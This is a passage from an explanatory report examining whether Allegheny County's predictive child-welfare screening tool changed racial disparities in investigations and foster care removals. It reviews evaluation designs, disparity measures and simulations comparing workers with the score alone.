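Coston and colleagues then tested what happens when a developer equalises error rates using recorded outcomes. They used only simulated data because the error rates in the Allegheny data were already balanced by race. In the simulation, both groups had the same risk and benefited equally from intervention, but 71% of one group received it and 40% of the other. The rates below are averages over the scores, with no cutoff.

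| | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| **False negative rate** | | |
| Recorded outcomes, before the fix | 58% | 56% |
| Recorded outcomes, after the fix | 63% | 63% |
| Risk without intervention, before the fix | 50% | 50% |
| Risk without intervention, after the fix | 58% | 64% |
| **False positive rate** | | |
| Recorded outcomes, before the fix | 39% | 39% |
| Recorded outcomes, after the fix | 35% | 35% |
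| Risk without intervention, before the fix | 33% | 33% |
| Risk without intervention, after the fix | 30% | 34% |

The fix removed a two-point gap in the recorded false negative rates but created a six-point gap in the rates that matter for the decision, to the disadvantage of the group that had received less help. Coston and colleagues prove that equality on recorded outcomes implies equality on Y⁰ only under a balance condition, which is unlikely to hold where officials treat equally risky people differently by race.

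In this literature, "counterfactual fairness" often means instead that a decision would have been the same if the person had been of another race. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) rejects that test for child protection because a screener has to respond to the danger a child is in now, even if that danger would have been different had the child lived their whole life as a member of another race.

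### Unwarranted disparity

While Coston and colleagues evaluate a model, Baron and colleagues use Michigan records to examine whether staff treat Black and white children differently when the children have the same potential for future maltreatment.

Researchers usually compare screen-in rates after adjusting for factors such as poverty and type of allegation. This can mislead if the adjustment omits factors that affect risk or includes factors through which discrimination works. For example, if officials scrutinise poor families more closely and Black families are more often poor, adjusting for poverty hides part of the unequal treatment.

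Baron and colleagues instead define Y\* = 1 for a child who would be maltreated again if left at home, and Y\* = 0 for one who would not. Their main stand-in is another investigation within six months. They then take the racial gap in screen-in rates separately for each kind of child:

Δ₁ = Pr(D = 1 | Black, Y\* = 1) − Pr(D = 1 | white, Y\* = 1)

Δ₀ = Pr(D = 1 | Black, Y\* = 0) − Pr(D = 1 | white, Y\* = 0)

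The unwarranted disparity is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of child is:

Δ = μΔ₁ + (1 − μ)Δ₀, where μ is the share of all children with Y\* = 1

Δ₁ is a gap in true positive rates and Δ₀ is a gap in false positive rates, so this measure expresses the equal error rates criterion as one number.

The definition greatly reduces the amount of missing data. Y\* concerns a child left at home, with or without an investigation, so it is hidden only for children who go into foster care. In Michigan that was 2% of calls, whereas staff screened in 60%. For each race r, the screen-in rate among children with Y\* = 1 can then be rewritten as:

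Pr(D = 1 | r, Y\* = 1) = 1 − Pr(D = 0 and Y\* = 1 | r) / μᵣ

The numerator, the share of children whom staff screened out and who were later investigated, is on record. Only μᵣ, the share of all children of that race with Y\* = 1, is unknown. The rate for children with Y\* = 0 works the same way.

Baron and colleagues estimate μᵣ using the random assignment of calls to screeners. Michigan's hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, so within a shift all screeners get a similar mix of families. If none of a screener's calls led to foster care, all the children on those calls would stay at home, and the later investigation rate for each race would equal μᵣ. Many screeners have foster care rates close to zero, so they can extend the trend across screeners to zero even if no screener has that rate. The resulting estimates of μᵣ are 12.9% for Black children and 14.1% for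 white children.

This approach assumes that an investigation does not itself change Y\*. Baron and colleagues tested this assumption and estimated the effect at between −0.6 and +1.4 percentage points, but each figure has a standard error of 3 points, so effects of several points remain possible. Coston and colleagues' results suggest that investigations in Allegheny did reduce later reports. The overall screening gap hardly changes when μᵣ changes by a point or two, but the split between Δ₁ and Δ₀ is more sensitive.

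Baron and colleagues studied 206,570 calls from 2017 to 2019 and found that screeners were 5 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child than a white child with the same potential for maltreatment. The gap with conventional adjustment was 3.7 points. Among screened-in children, investigators were 1.7 points more likely to place the Black child in foster care, compared with an average placement rate of 3.4%. Over the whole process, a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in placement. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of that disparity and investigators for the rest.

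The screening gap was larger among children who would have been safe at home (5.2 points) than among those who would not (3.8 points), so many of the extra investigations of Black families were unnecessary by this measure. The placement gap, by contrast, was concentrated among children at risk, of whom 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children entered foster care. Baron and colleagues suggest that the system may be failing to protect white children. That interpretation assumes that foster care is good for such children, as earlier research in Michigan found, and it doesn't account for the harm of removal to parents.

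If people report Black families more readily, re-investigation overstates the risk to Black children, so the true disparity is larger than the estimate. Baron, Doyle and colleagues, in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, found that investigators' records of race disagreed with families' own accounts for 8–9% of Black and white children, and that these mismatches also hid about 24% of the unwarranted disparity in placement.

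### When screeners are not randomly assigned

Without random assignment, a screener whose calls rarely lead to foster care may just have received safer families. The evaluator then can't infer μᵣ from the trend across screeners and has to consider every value that the missing outcomes allow.

For Black children in Michigan, 2.6% of calls led to placement, and 12.8% of the remaining children were investigated again. If none of the placed children would have been maltreated at home, μᵣ is 12.5%. If all of them would have been, it is 15.1%. The same reasoning gives 13.7% to 15.4% for white children. Every combination of values within those limits fits the data and implies its own disparity, so the disparity can only be given as a range. In Michigan that range is very narrow, from 4.95 to about 5.1 percentage points, because so few children are placed.

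Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, applied bounds of this kind to national data on investigated children. They raised the lower limit by assuming that children in foster care would have faced at least as much risk at home as the children who stayed there. This assumption is plausible unless officials choose worse than at random. The disparity they found was 42% larger than conventional estimates and declined between 2008 and 2020.

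Allegheny's screeners do not appear to receive calls at random, so Rittenhouse and colleagues could report only ranges of roughly 9 to 10 percentage points before the AFST and 6 to 7 after it. They measured foster care placement within six months instead of re-investigation, because the AFST directly influences who is investigated again. They report similar results with either measure.

After the switch, a single risk threshold applied to everyone will usually produce a gap when one group has more high-risk cases, as Corbett-Davies and Goel showed for error rates. In Michigan, white children had the slightly higher measured risk, so this effect cannot explain why screeners favoured investigating Black children. In Allegheny, referrals involving Black children were more likely to end in removal. With removal as the measure, some of the disparity labelled unwarranted could therefore appear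 even if screeners had judged every family's risk accurately and applied the same standard to all.

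## Did the Allegheny tool narrow the racial gap?

Racial gaps in screening and in foster care removal were smaller in Allegheny County after it adopted the AFST than before. It is harder to establish how much of the change the tool caused, because the county gave it to all its screeners at once. That left no comparable group of discretionary referrals screened without the tool, so researchers have had to compare the years before August 2016 with the years after.

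Three evaluations have addressed this question. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, two Stanford University researchers, conducted the first two under contract to the county. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) examined Version 1, and *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) examined its successor. Rittenhouse and colleagues conducted the third, which has the most data and the most careful design.

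| | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019 | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023 | Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | January 2015 to July 2016 | January 2015 to July 2016 | January 2010 to July 2016 |
| With the tool | December 2016 to May 2018 | October 2019 to October 2020 | August 2016 to September 2019 |
| What they counted | Each child on each referral | Each child in each cluster of referrals | Each referral |
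| Main method | Trends in monthly rates | Regression, with mandatory referrals for comparison | Change in the Black–white gap, with mandatory referrals as a control for removals |

### The first evaluation

In 2019, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 referred afterward. They excluded the tool's first four months because the software initially produced a score only if the county already had a record of a child on the call. As a result, many newborns received no score, even when the county had a lot of information about their parents.

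They measured the share of referred children whom staff screened in, and what they called the accuracy of screen-ins and screen-outs. They counted a screen-in as accurate if the agency took further action after an investigation, usually by opening a case, or if the child had a new referral within 60 days. A screen-out was accurate if the child had no new referral in that time.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
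|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 43.7% | 42.9% | 53.1% | 50.3% | 9.4 points | 7.4 points |
| Screen-ins followed by action or a new referral | 39.3% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 47.5% | 8.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Screen-outs with no new referral | 84.1% | 83.8% | 84.4% | 83.0% | 0.4 points | −0.8 points |

The screening gap shrank by two points because staff investigated a smaller share of Black children. The gap in the second row almost closed because the rate for white children rose by seven points, while the rate for Black children hardly moved.

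Simple averages like these can mislead if the rates were already moving before the tool arrived. The evaluators therefore also ran an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the monthly rates before a change and tests whether the line jumps or bends afterwards. In simplified form:

rate = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the tool

Here "after" is 0 before the tool and 1 once it is in use, so c is the size of the jump and d is the change in slope. The full model has a second pair of terms for the change in state reporting law at the end of 2014. The method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly when the tool came into use.

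By this test, the accuracy of screen-ins jumped by 10 points for white children and 8 for Black children. It then declined by 0.58 points a month for Black children and 0.25 for white children, though the decline for white children was too small to distinguish from no decline. The evaluators concluded that the tool had brought no significant overall gain in accuracy for Black children. They estimated that staff correctly screened in about 24 more children a month than before, almost all of them white.

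The time series on screening is less favorable to the tool. Before the AFST, the share of children whom staff screened in had been falling, and falling faster for Black children than for white children. The tool largely halted the decline, most noticeably for Black children. If the earlier trend had continued, the racial gap in investigations would have narrowed without the AFST, possibly by more than it did with it. It is far from certain that the trend would have continued, because 19 months is a short period from which to project. The decline also followed a surge in referrals under the new law, and screening might have stabilized once the surge had passed.

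Several other things changed at about the same time. The county relaxed its field-screen rule for children aged four to six, and call screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began making their own recommendations. Record-keeping changed too. The share of children whose race was recorded as other than Black or white, or as not determined, fell from 12.3% to 7.1%, so the groups before and after do not match exactly.

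Both measures of accuracy rely on new referrals, so biased reporting can distort them. If neighbours or teachers report Black families too readily, a groundless second call makes a sensible screen-out look like a mistake and an unnecessary investigation look justified. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges the problem with screen-outs. About two-thirds of the additional children whom the evaluators counted as wrongly screened out were Black, and the county advised caution about the figure for that reason.

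The evaluators found "no large or consistent differences" between racial groups in how the tool had affected these outcomes. The county was more positive. Its summary listed a reduction in the racial disparity in case openings among the key findings, and its press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), included reduced racial disparity among the headline results. Both accounts fit the data, because the difference between Black and white families narrowed at one stage of the process but the evaluators found no consistent pattern across several outcomes.

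### Opening more white families' cases

According to the county's summary, the disparity in case openings fell mainly because the agency opened cases for more white children. Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group, objected that this was the worst possible way to close a gap. He argued that agencies already investigate and remove far too many children, and that an investigation can traumatise a child even if the child is not removed. In his view, the remedy is "treating black families more like white families, not the other way around".

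Wexler also thought that the evaluators' measure of accuracy was circular. Investigators do not see the score, but they know that the tool exists and probably helped send them to the house, which might make them reluctant to conclude that nothing was wrong. He also pointed to foster care entries, which rose from about 1,000 in a typical year to 1,200 in 2017 and fell back to 1,019 in 2018. He did not claim to know whether the AFST had contributed, but he criticised the evaluation for not addressing it.

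Allegheny County Department of Human Services had already given part of an answer in the summary he was criticising. It argued that because investigators do not see the score, a rise in case openings reflects a real change in which families staff chose to investigate. The figures do not settle the dispute. The averages did not rise for Black families, as they should have if knowing about the tool had made investigators more cautious in general. But the time series shows an initial jump for both groups that faded faster for Black children, and nervousness about a new tool could produce this pattern.

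Wexler overstates what happened to the white families. An opened case means that the agency has decided the family needs services or monitoring, but he treats it as a finding that the parents abused their child. The share of white children screened in for investigation fell slightly, while the share of those investigations that led to an opened case rose.

These corrections don't answer his main objection, which is about what equality is for. If staff had been overlooking white children in danger, the additional cases corrected that mistake, and the earlier gap was partly a failure to protect those children. If opened cases usually do families more harm than good, the county had only spread the harm more evenly. Determining which is true would require evidence on how the children fared, not just the number of opened cases.

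### The second evaluation

The agency was no longer opening more cases by the second evaluation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the same period before the tool with the year from late October 2019, by which time the county had widened the low-risk protocol. They grouped referrals within 14 days of each other into one episode, and studied 31,379 children in discretionary episodes before the tool and 20,114 after. They followed the children for 180 days and adjusted for age, sex, risk category, referral history and other characteristics.

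After the agency adopted the tool, the screen-in rate rose by 2 percentage points, almost entirely because of referrals under the high-risk protocol. The rate rose for both races but more for white children, which narrowed the gap. Among children screened in, the share whose families the agency accepted for services fell by 8 points. That share fell for both groups, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

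Removals followed a similar pattern. Before the tool, 7.3% of screened-in white children and 8.7% of screened-in Black children entered foster care within 180 days. In the later period, the figures fell to 5.9% and 5.0%. The agency closed this gap by removing a smaller share of screened-in children of both races, which is much closer to what Wexler had asked for.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* converts these changes into shares of the original gap:

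| Outcome | Share of the gap closed | Marked as statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 32% | No |
| Case opened | 92% | Yes |
| Removal within six months | 100% | No |

The removal gap in the last row was only 1.4 points before the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that this gap was statistically significant before the tool and no longer significant after it, but that does not establish that the gap changed. A gap can lose significance because the later sample is smaller or the outcome rarer, and the county's table does not mark the reduction itself as significant.

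There is reason to doubt that the tool caused the overall fall in removals. Removals fell by a third after both mandatory and discretionary referrals, although the score plays no role in deciding whether to investigate mandatory ones. Case openings also fell by similar proportions in the two groups, 18% and 20%. Some wider change in the county's policy or practice probably explains much of both declines. The narrowing of the racial gap in case openings is better evidence for the tool, since the gap shrank by 92% for discretionary referrals and only 15% for mandatory ones. Results on other outcomes were mixed, and some racial differences after screen-in, such as in later referrals, grew wider.

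The timing of the two periods is the worst problem for this evaluation. They are more than three years apart, and the county used Version 1 for most of that interval. More than half of the later period also fell after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which closed schools, disrupted services and kept families at home. The evaluators included a term for the pandemic in their model. As they describe it, though, the term adjusts for the pandemic's overall effect on children's outcomes but not for any difference in its effect on Black and white children. If the pandemic affected the two groups differently, the estimate of the tool's effect would include that difference.

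Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledged these limits and concluded only that the tool and the changes that accompanied it had "modestly narrowed" racial differences. They also suggested that the combined effect may be more useful to know, because an agency is unlikely to introduce a tool without changing its policies too. The county compared their results with those of the Colorado trial and an early draft by Rittenhouse and her co-authors, and called the agreement striking. However, two of the three studies use overlapping records from the same county, so they can share errors.

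### Nearly 80,000 referrals

Rittenhouse and colleagues ended their data in September 2019 so that they could follow every referral for six months before the pandemic. The data begin in 2010 and include more than six years of screening without the tool. The sample of 79,725 discretionary referrals excludes referrals of families who already had an open case and referrals from truancy courts.

To find out whether the gap between Black and white referrals changed when the tool arrived, they estimated an equation that in outline is:

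screened in = β₀ × Black + β₁ × Post + β₂ × (Black × Post) + controls

Black is 1 if any child on the referral is Black, and Post is 1 if the county received the referral after it introduced the tool. The coefficient β₀ is the gap before the tool, β₁ is the change for white referrals, and β₂ is the additional change for Black referrals, which is the change in the gap. Without controls, the screen-in rate fell by 0.7 points for white referrals and by 4.0 points for Black referrals. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points, from 10.9 to 7.6, mainly because staff investigated a smaller share of Black referrals.

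The controls matter because the mix of referrals changed. The opioid crisis, for instance, mainly affected white communities during these years and could have made white referrals more serious. Rittenhouse and her co-authors adjusted for the type of allegation, who made the report, the number and ages of the children, and any mention of drugs or alcohol. They also calculated the Version 3 score that each referral since 2013 would have received, whether or not the tool was in use at the time. This let them compare Black and white referrals with the same score.

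| Referrals compared | Gap before the tool | Change | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, unadjusted | 10.9 points | −3.3 | 31% |
| Similar allegations, reporters and children | 8.5 points | −2.8 | 33% |
| Also the same risk score | 6.4 points | −3.1 | 48% |
| Scores of 18 to 20 only | 9.2 points | −6.0 | 65% |

These estimates are reasonably precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 4.7 points for the unadjusted change. The results were similar when the researchers left out families with another referral in the previous year, and when they left out referrals made by the agency's own workers.

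### The effect of the default

The largest change was among referrals with scores of 18 to 20. The gap narrowed somewhat at lower scores too, but the fall of 6.0 points at the top closed about two-thirds of the gap there. These are roughly the referrals that the high-risk protocol screens in by default. (The match is not exact, because the researchers grouped referrals by Version 3 scores and screeners saw scores from earlier versions for most of the period.)

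A default can narrow a gap even if it influences decisions about both races equally. Suppose staff would screen in 69% of high-scoring Black referrals and 60% of high-scoring white ones. If a default reverses half of the screen-outs in each group, the rates rise to 84.5% and 80%, and the gap falls from 9 points to 4.5. The white rate rises more because staff would have screened out a larger share of white referrals.

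Something like this appears to have happened in Allegheny. Among the highest-scoring referrals, screen-in rates rose for both Black and white families, but more for white families. Wexler's objection applies to these referrals, because the gap narrowed through more investigations. It doesn't apply to screening as a whole, because the overall investigation rate for Black referrals fell. Black referrals are more likely to receive high scores, so a default that applies only to high scores could easily have widened the overall gap. The changes at other scores and the narrower gap among high scores were large enough to prevent that.

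Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the high-risk protocol and warn that a tool without a default might not have the same effect. This is plausible, but the comparison by score cannot separate the effect of the default from the effect of seeing the score. Screeners who saw a 19 with no default attached might also have investigated more white families. Comparing referrals just below and just above the cutoff would be a better test, since their risk is nearly the same but only those above it trigger the default. Supervisors also often overrode the default under Version 1, which was in use for most of the period, and this limited its effect.

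### Would the gap have narrowed anyway?

The screening estimates assume that, without the AFST, the gap between screen-in rates for Black and white referrals would have stayed the same after August 2016. This is known as the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe that outcome, but researchers can check whether the gap was stable before the tool was introduced.

Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated the gap separately for each quarter and each year. They found no consistent trend before the tool, and the gap fell sharply in 2016. The quarterly results are much less clear than the annual ones. The researchers compared every quarter with the spring of 2016, the last full quarter before the tool, when the gap was unusually small. By that comparison, the earlier gaps look significantly larger and the later ones look about the same, as though the tool had no effect. The researchers regard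 that quarter as an outlier, though its small gap would also fit the faster decline in Black screen-in rates that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince observed just before the tool arrived.

The pattern across scores supports the view that the tool narrowed the gap. To explain that pattern, another effort to reduce disparity would have had to work mainly on referrals with scores of 18 to 20, which screeners could not have identified before the AFST. A general decline in bias, or a change in who reports families, would be unlikely to affect those referrals in particular.

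Other changes to the hotline are harder to rule out. Rittenhouse and her co-authors write that, as far as they know, the timing of the tool was unrelated to any other change in screening, but the Stanford evaluators say the new field-screen rules and the new role for screeners accompanied it. Referrals involving Black children tend to include more young children, so a change in the rules for children aged four to six might have affected the two groups differently. Rittenhouse's team adjusted for children's ages, but this does not fully solve the problem if the rules for a given age changed when the tool was introduced. Their estimate is best read as the combined effect of the AFST and the policies introduced with it.

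In the annual estimates, the overall screening gap fell in the year the tool launched and then partly rebounded. The gap stayed down among the highest-scoring referrals, which suggests that the rebound came from lower-scoring ones, where screeners mostly had no default to follow. The 3.3-point figure is an average over about three years, so it probably overstates how much narrower the gap still was by 2019.

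### Removals

Referrals involving a Black child were 3.7 percentage points more likely than white referrals to lead to a removal within three months. After the tool was introduced, this gap fell by 1.9 points, about half. The estimate is statistically significant at the 1% level, but it again depends on the assumption that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

For removals, unlike screening, mandatory referrals can serve as a control group. The researchers subtracted the change in their racial gap from the change for discretionary referrals:

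effect of the tool = change in the gap for discretionary referrals − change in the gap for mandatory referrals

The gap narrowed by 1.8 points among discretionary referrals and by 0.1 among mandatory ones. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a narrowing of 1.7 points, or 48% of the original gap. This subtraction would remove the effect of, for example, a campaign to reduce racial bias among investigators, if the campaign affected both kinds of referral equally.

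The 1.7-point estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to almost exactly zero. The estimate is nearly the same as the simpler one, so the control group gives no sign that a county-wide trend caused the reduction. Using the control group does make the estimate less certain, because there are far fewer mandatory referrals and the county had deleted its records of those made before 2015. A sceptic can reasonably say that the better design falls short of the usual standard of proof, but not that it found no effect.

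If the tool did narrow the removal gap, staff must have investigated fewer Black children who were likely to enter foster care, or more white children who were. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the increase for white children was at least part of the explanation, because screened-out referrals that were followed by a removal became rarer for both groups and fell more steeply for white children. The unadjusted removal rates since 2015 suggest that the decrease for Black children mattered too. The share of discretionary referrals leading to a removal rose by about 0.5 percentage points for white families and fell by about 1.4 points for Black families.

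These figures count removals among all referrals, including those that staff screened out. That is an advantage over the second Stanford evaluation, which measured removals only among screened-in children. If a tool changes which families staff investigate, the removal rate among investigated children can change even if the total number of removals stays the same.

### Children with the same potential for maltreatment

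Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so a narrower gap in investigations is not necessarily fairer. It could mean that staff now miss more Black children who need protection. The measure of unwarranted disparity is meant to address this problem.

Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated an unwarranted disparity of 8.8 to 10.4 points before the AFST and 6.2 to 7.2 points after it. These ranges do not overlap, and they imply a reduction of 1.6 to 4.2 points. Before the tool, the disparity was largest among high-scoring referrals, and it fell most there. About 70% of the unwarranted disparity remained.

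The researchers also looked at error rates, because an agency could reduce unwarranted disparity by failing to investigate endangered Black children as often as it already failed to investigate endangered white ones. By their definitions, both false positives and false negatives became less common for each group.

They also found that, among 29 screeners with at least 20 calls in each period, the racial gap varied much less from one screener to the next after the tool came in, and the most extreme gaps disappeared. The first Stanford evaluation had found no significant change in consistency, but it covered only 11 screeners, and the evaluators warned that they could have missed anything except a large shift. It also compared screeners' overall rates and their rates for each race, rather than the gap between the races. The finding about the 29 screeners is not conclusive either, because a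 screener with only 20 calls can show a large racial gap by chance.

### The developers' role and the earlier figures

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the 2026 study's three authors, have a past connection to the AFST. They disclose that they still work with Allegheny County on other projects and have interests in Social Data Analytics, a company that sells data consulting. The disclosure lists no such connection for Rittenhouse, the lead author. Other researchers can apply to the county for the same data and check the results, which depend heavily on choices such as the starting year and the control group.

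The published estimates are smaller than those the county has publicised. In a 2024 review of the research, Allegheny County Department of Human Services cited a 2023 draft of the study as finding that the AFST had cut the screening gap for the highest-risk referrals by 83%, from 10.6 points to 1.8. The published figure is 65%, and the reduction in the removal gap is about half, compared with 73% in the draft, although the draft's removal figure covered only screened-in referrals. The department's public web page, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, gives the 83% and 73% figures under the statement that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities".

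## Would the algorithm alone have been more unequal than the workers?

If Allegheny County had used a fixed AFST score cutoff alone to decide which referrals to screen in, it would have investigated Black and white children at far more unequal rates than its workers did. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reached this conclusion by simulation, and it has held up on corrected data. The finding does not show whether giving workers the score made their own decisions more or less equal.

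### Simulating decisions without the workers

Cheng and colleagues used records of discretionary referrals from August 2016 to May 2018, when the county was using Version 1 of the tool. Each record covered one child on one referral, so a call about three siblings counted three times. The simulated policy screened in every record whose referral scored 15 or more and screened out the rest.

The researchers chose a cutoff of 15 because the software labelled scores from 15 to 20 as high risk, and because about as many children would be investigated as under the workers' decisions. Using the cutoff alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who could see a score but did not have to follow it, screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. A cutoff of 15 produces nearly the largest gap of any cutoff from 10 to 20, but all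 of them produce a larger gap than the workers' decisions did.

The workers departed from the policy in both directions. They screened out some children whom the policy would have investigated, and these made up 22% of all Black children and 18% of all white children. They also investigated some children whom the policy would have screened out, and these made up about 13% of all Black children and, by the study's totals, 19.5% of all white children. Not all of these differences were overrides, because a software fault sometimes showed screeners the wrong score until December 2017. The simulation used corrected scores, so a worker who seems to have disagreed with the tool may have seen a different score.

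### What survived the corrected data

In April 2022, shortly before the team presented the paper, the county told them that its own analysts used different data. The team's files contained errors in children's ID numbers and lacked the variable that the county uses to mark families with an open case, about whom screeners have no decision to make. The county sent new files, and the team reran every calculation. The number of entries after the tool's launch fell from 51,750 to 35,697. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives both sets of results.

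| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| **Screened in by the score alone** | | |
| Black children | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| White children | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Gap | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| **Screened in by workers with the tool** | | |
| Black children | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| White children | 52.8% | 43.1% |
| Gap | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| **Accuracy, all children** | | |
| Score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
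| Workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| **Racial gap in accuracy** | | |
| Score alone | 13.5 points | 13.6 points |
| Workers with the tool | 5.4 points | 5.8 points |

The finding on disparity held up, but the volumes no longer matched. Among Black and white children together, the score alone would have screened in 59%, while the workers screened in 47%. A policy that investigates more children can produce a larger gap for that reason alone. The higher volume probably doesn't explain the result, because Version 1's mandatory flag covered only 27% of the same children and still had a wider gap than the workers' decisions did, applying to 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children.

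*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) also found much larger disparities for the score alone than for workers using it. An Associated Press article, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022), gives figures from what appears to be the same study. If the score alone had screened in a comparable share of calls, the county would have investigated two-thirds of Black children and about half of all others.

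Correcting the data reversed the accuracy ranking. Stapleton and colleagues counted a screen-in as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or was reported again within two months, and a screen-out as accurate if neither happened. The score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. They no longer think their analysis can show which is more accurate.

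Much of this reversal probably comes from the number of investigations. The original paper's breakdown by score implies that about 21% of children entered foster care or had another report within the time limits, so an agency that investigated nobody would have been about 79% accurate. Any policy can therefore raise its accuracy by investigating fewer children, even if it chooses at random which ones to drop. The workers investigated 4 percentage points fewer children than the score would have in the original data, and 13 points fewer in the corrected data. That change alone would account for roughly 5 of the 6.5 points by which the comparison shifted in the workers' favour.

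The same arithmetic weakens the original paper's suggestion that workers improved accuracy when they departed from high scores. Among children with a mandatory flag, the workers' decisions were 37.5% accurate, compared with 32.1% if they had screened in every child. But supervisors screened out 21% of these children, and choosing that 21% at random would have raised accuracy to about 40%. Either the supervisors chose slightly worse than chance, or screened-out families were more likely to be reported again because nobody had investigated them. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because Cheng and colleagues had to judge simulated decisions by what happened after the real ones, a problem they acknowledge.

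### Why compare workers with a policy nobody adopted?

Allegheny County never proposed making screening decisions by score alone. Its officials told the Associated Press that the research was "hypothetical" and that workers can always override the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the exercise "purely theoretical" for the same reason.

Cheng and colleagues accept that the county uses the tool only to assist its staff. They made the comparison partly because critics, including the political scientist Virginia Eubanks and the NCCPR, fear that an agency short of money will eventually automate screening. They also wanted to know what the workers contribute. Child welfare workers have made racially unequal decisions without algorithms, and earlier research on courts found that judges departed from risk scores in ways that widened racial gaps, so it was unclear whether human discretion would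 help.

These are good reasons to run the simulation, which is also relevant to rules that only partly automate a decision. Cheng and colleagues warn that a default such as the mandatory flag could discourage workers from disagreeing when they should. Later evidence from Allegheny is more favourable to defaults than this warning suggests, since the racial gap narrowed most among the referrals with the highest scores.

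The simulation describes Version 1. A policy based on a later version, which lacked the re-referral model, might have had a smaller gap. The study also compares raw screen-in rates. Cheng and colleagues say they did not work out how much of the difference was warranted by children's needs, so the workers' smaller gap was not necessarily fairer.

### How the before-and-after studies can also be right

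The simulation compares the score alone with workers who use it, while the before-and-after studies compare workers with and without the score. A score used alone can produce more unequal decisions than the workers do and still make the workers' decisions more equal, because a racial gap in screening can come both from one group having higher scores and from staff treating referrals with the same score differently.

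Suppose 60% of Black referrals and 40% of white referrals have high scores. Without the tool, staff screen in 60% of high-scoring and 40% of low-scoring Black referrals, compared with 50% and 30% of white referrals. With the tool, they screen in 60% of high-scoring and 35% of low-scoring referrals in both groups.

| Who decides | Black referrals screened in | White referrals screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
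| Workers without the tool | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Score alone | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The score has the largest racial gap of the three, yet it narrows the workers' gap because it leads them to treat similar referrals alike. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they compared Black and white referrals with the same score. The workers also limit the effect of the score gap, because they screen out many high-scoring referrals and investigate some low-scoring ones.

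Stapleton, quoted by Ho and Burke, said that the tool was "not decreasing the impact among Black families". The simulation can't support that claim, because it has no group of workers without the tool. The team's before-and-after figures give the claim some support. In the corrected data, workers screened in 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children before the tool, a gap of 7.8 points. With the tool, the gap fell only to 7.1 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the unadjusted gap fell from 10.9 points to 7.6.

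Rittenhouse and colleagues counted each referral once and classed it as Black if any child on it was Black. Stapleton and colleagues counted each child separately, classing a child as Black if Black was among the child's recorded races and as white only if white was the only race recorded. All the children on a referral get the same decision, so when children are counted separately, a family with one Black child and one white child adds the same decision to both groups, which brings the two groups' rates closer together. Counting children also gives large families more weight.

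Stapleton and colleagues' baseline also starts later, in January 2015, when the screen-in rate for Black children was already falling, while the other study's starts in 2010. But unit and starting date can't fully explain the different results, because Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also counted children from January 2015 and found that the gap fell from 9.4 points to 7.4.

Deciding which referrals to exclude seems to matter just as much. The gap before the tool was 11.3 points in the original data, so the correction changed it by 3.5 points, slightly more than the entire fall that Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute to the tool. The estimate from Rittenhouse and colleagues still deserves more weight, because Cheng and colleagues did not adjust for changes in the mix of referrals and warn against treating their before-and-after figures as the tool's effect.

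### When the tool showed the wrong score

The simulation shows that workers often departed from the score, but not whether they had good reason to. The software fault let researchers examine this. During the fault, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could miss parts of a family's history. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in the first version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 discretionary referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. They first checked whether workers had paid attention to the tool. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45% after the tool was introduced, probably because the agency was already investigating as many families as it could. But workers changed which families they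 investigated. Among referrals whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%.

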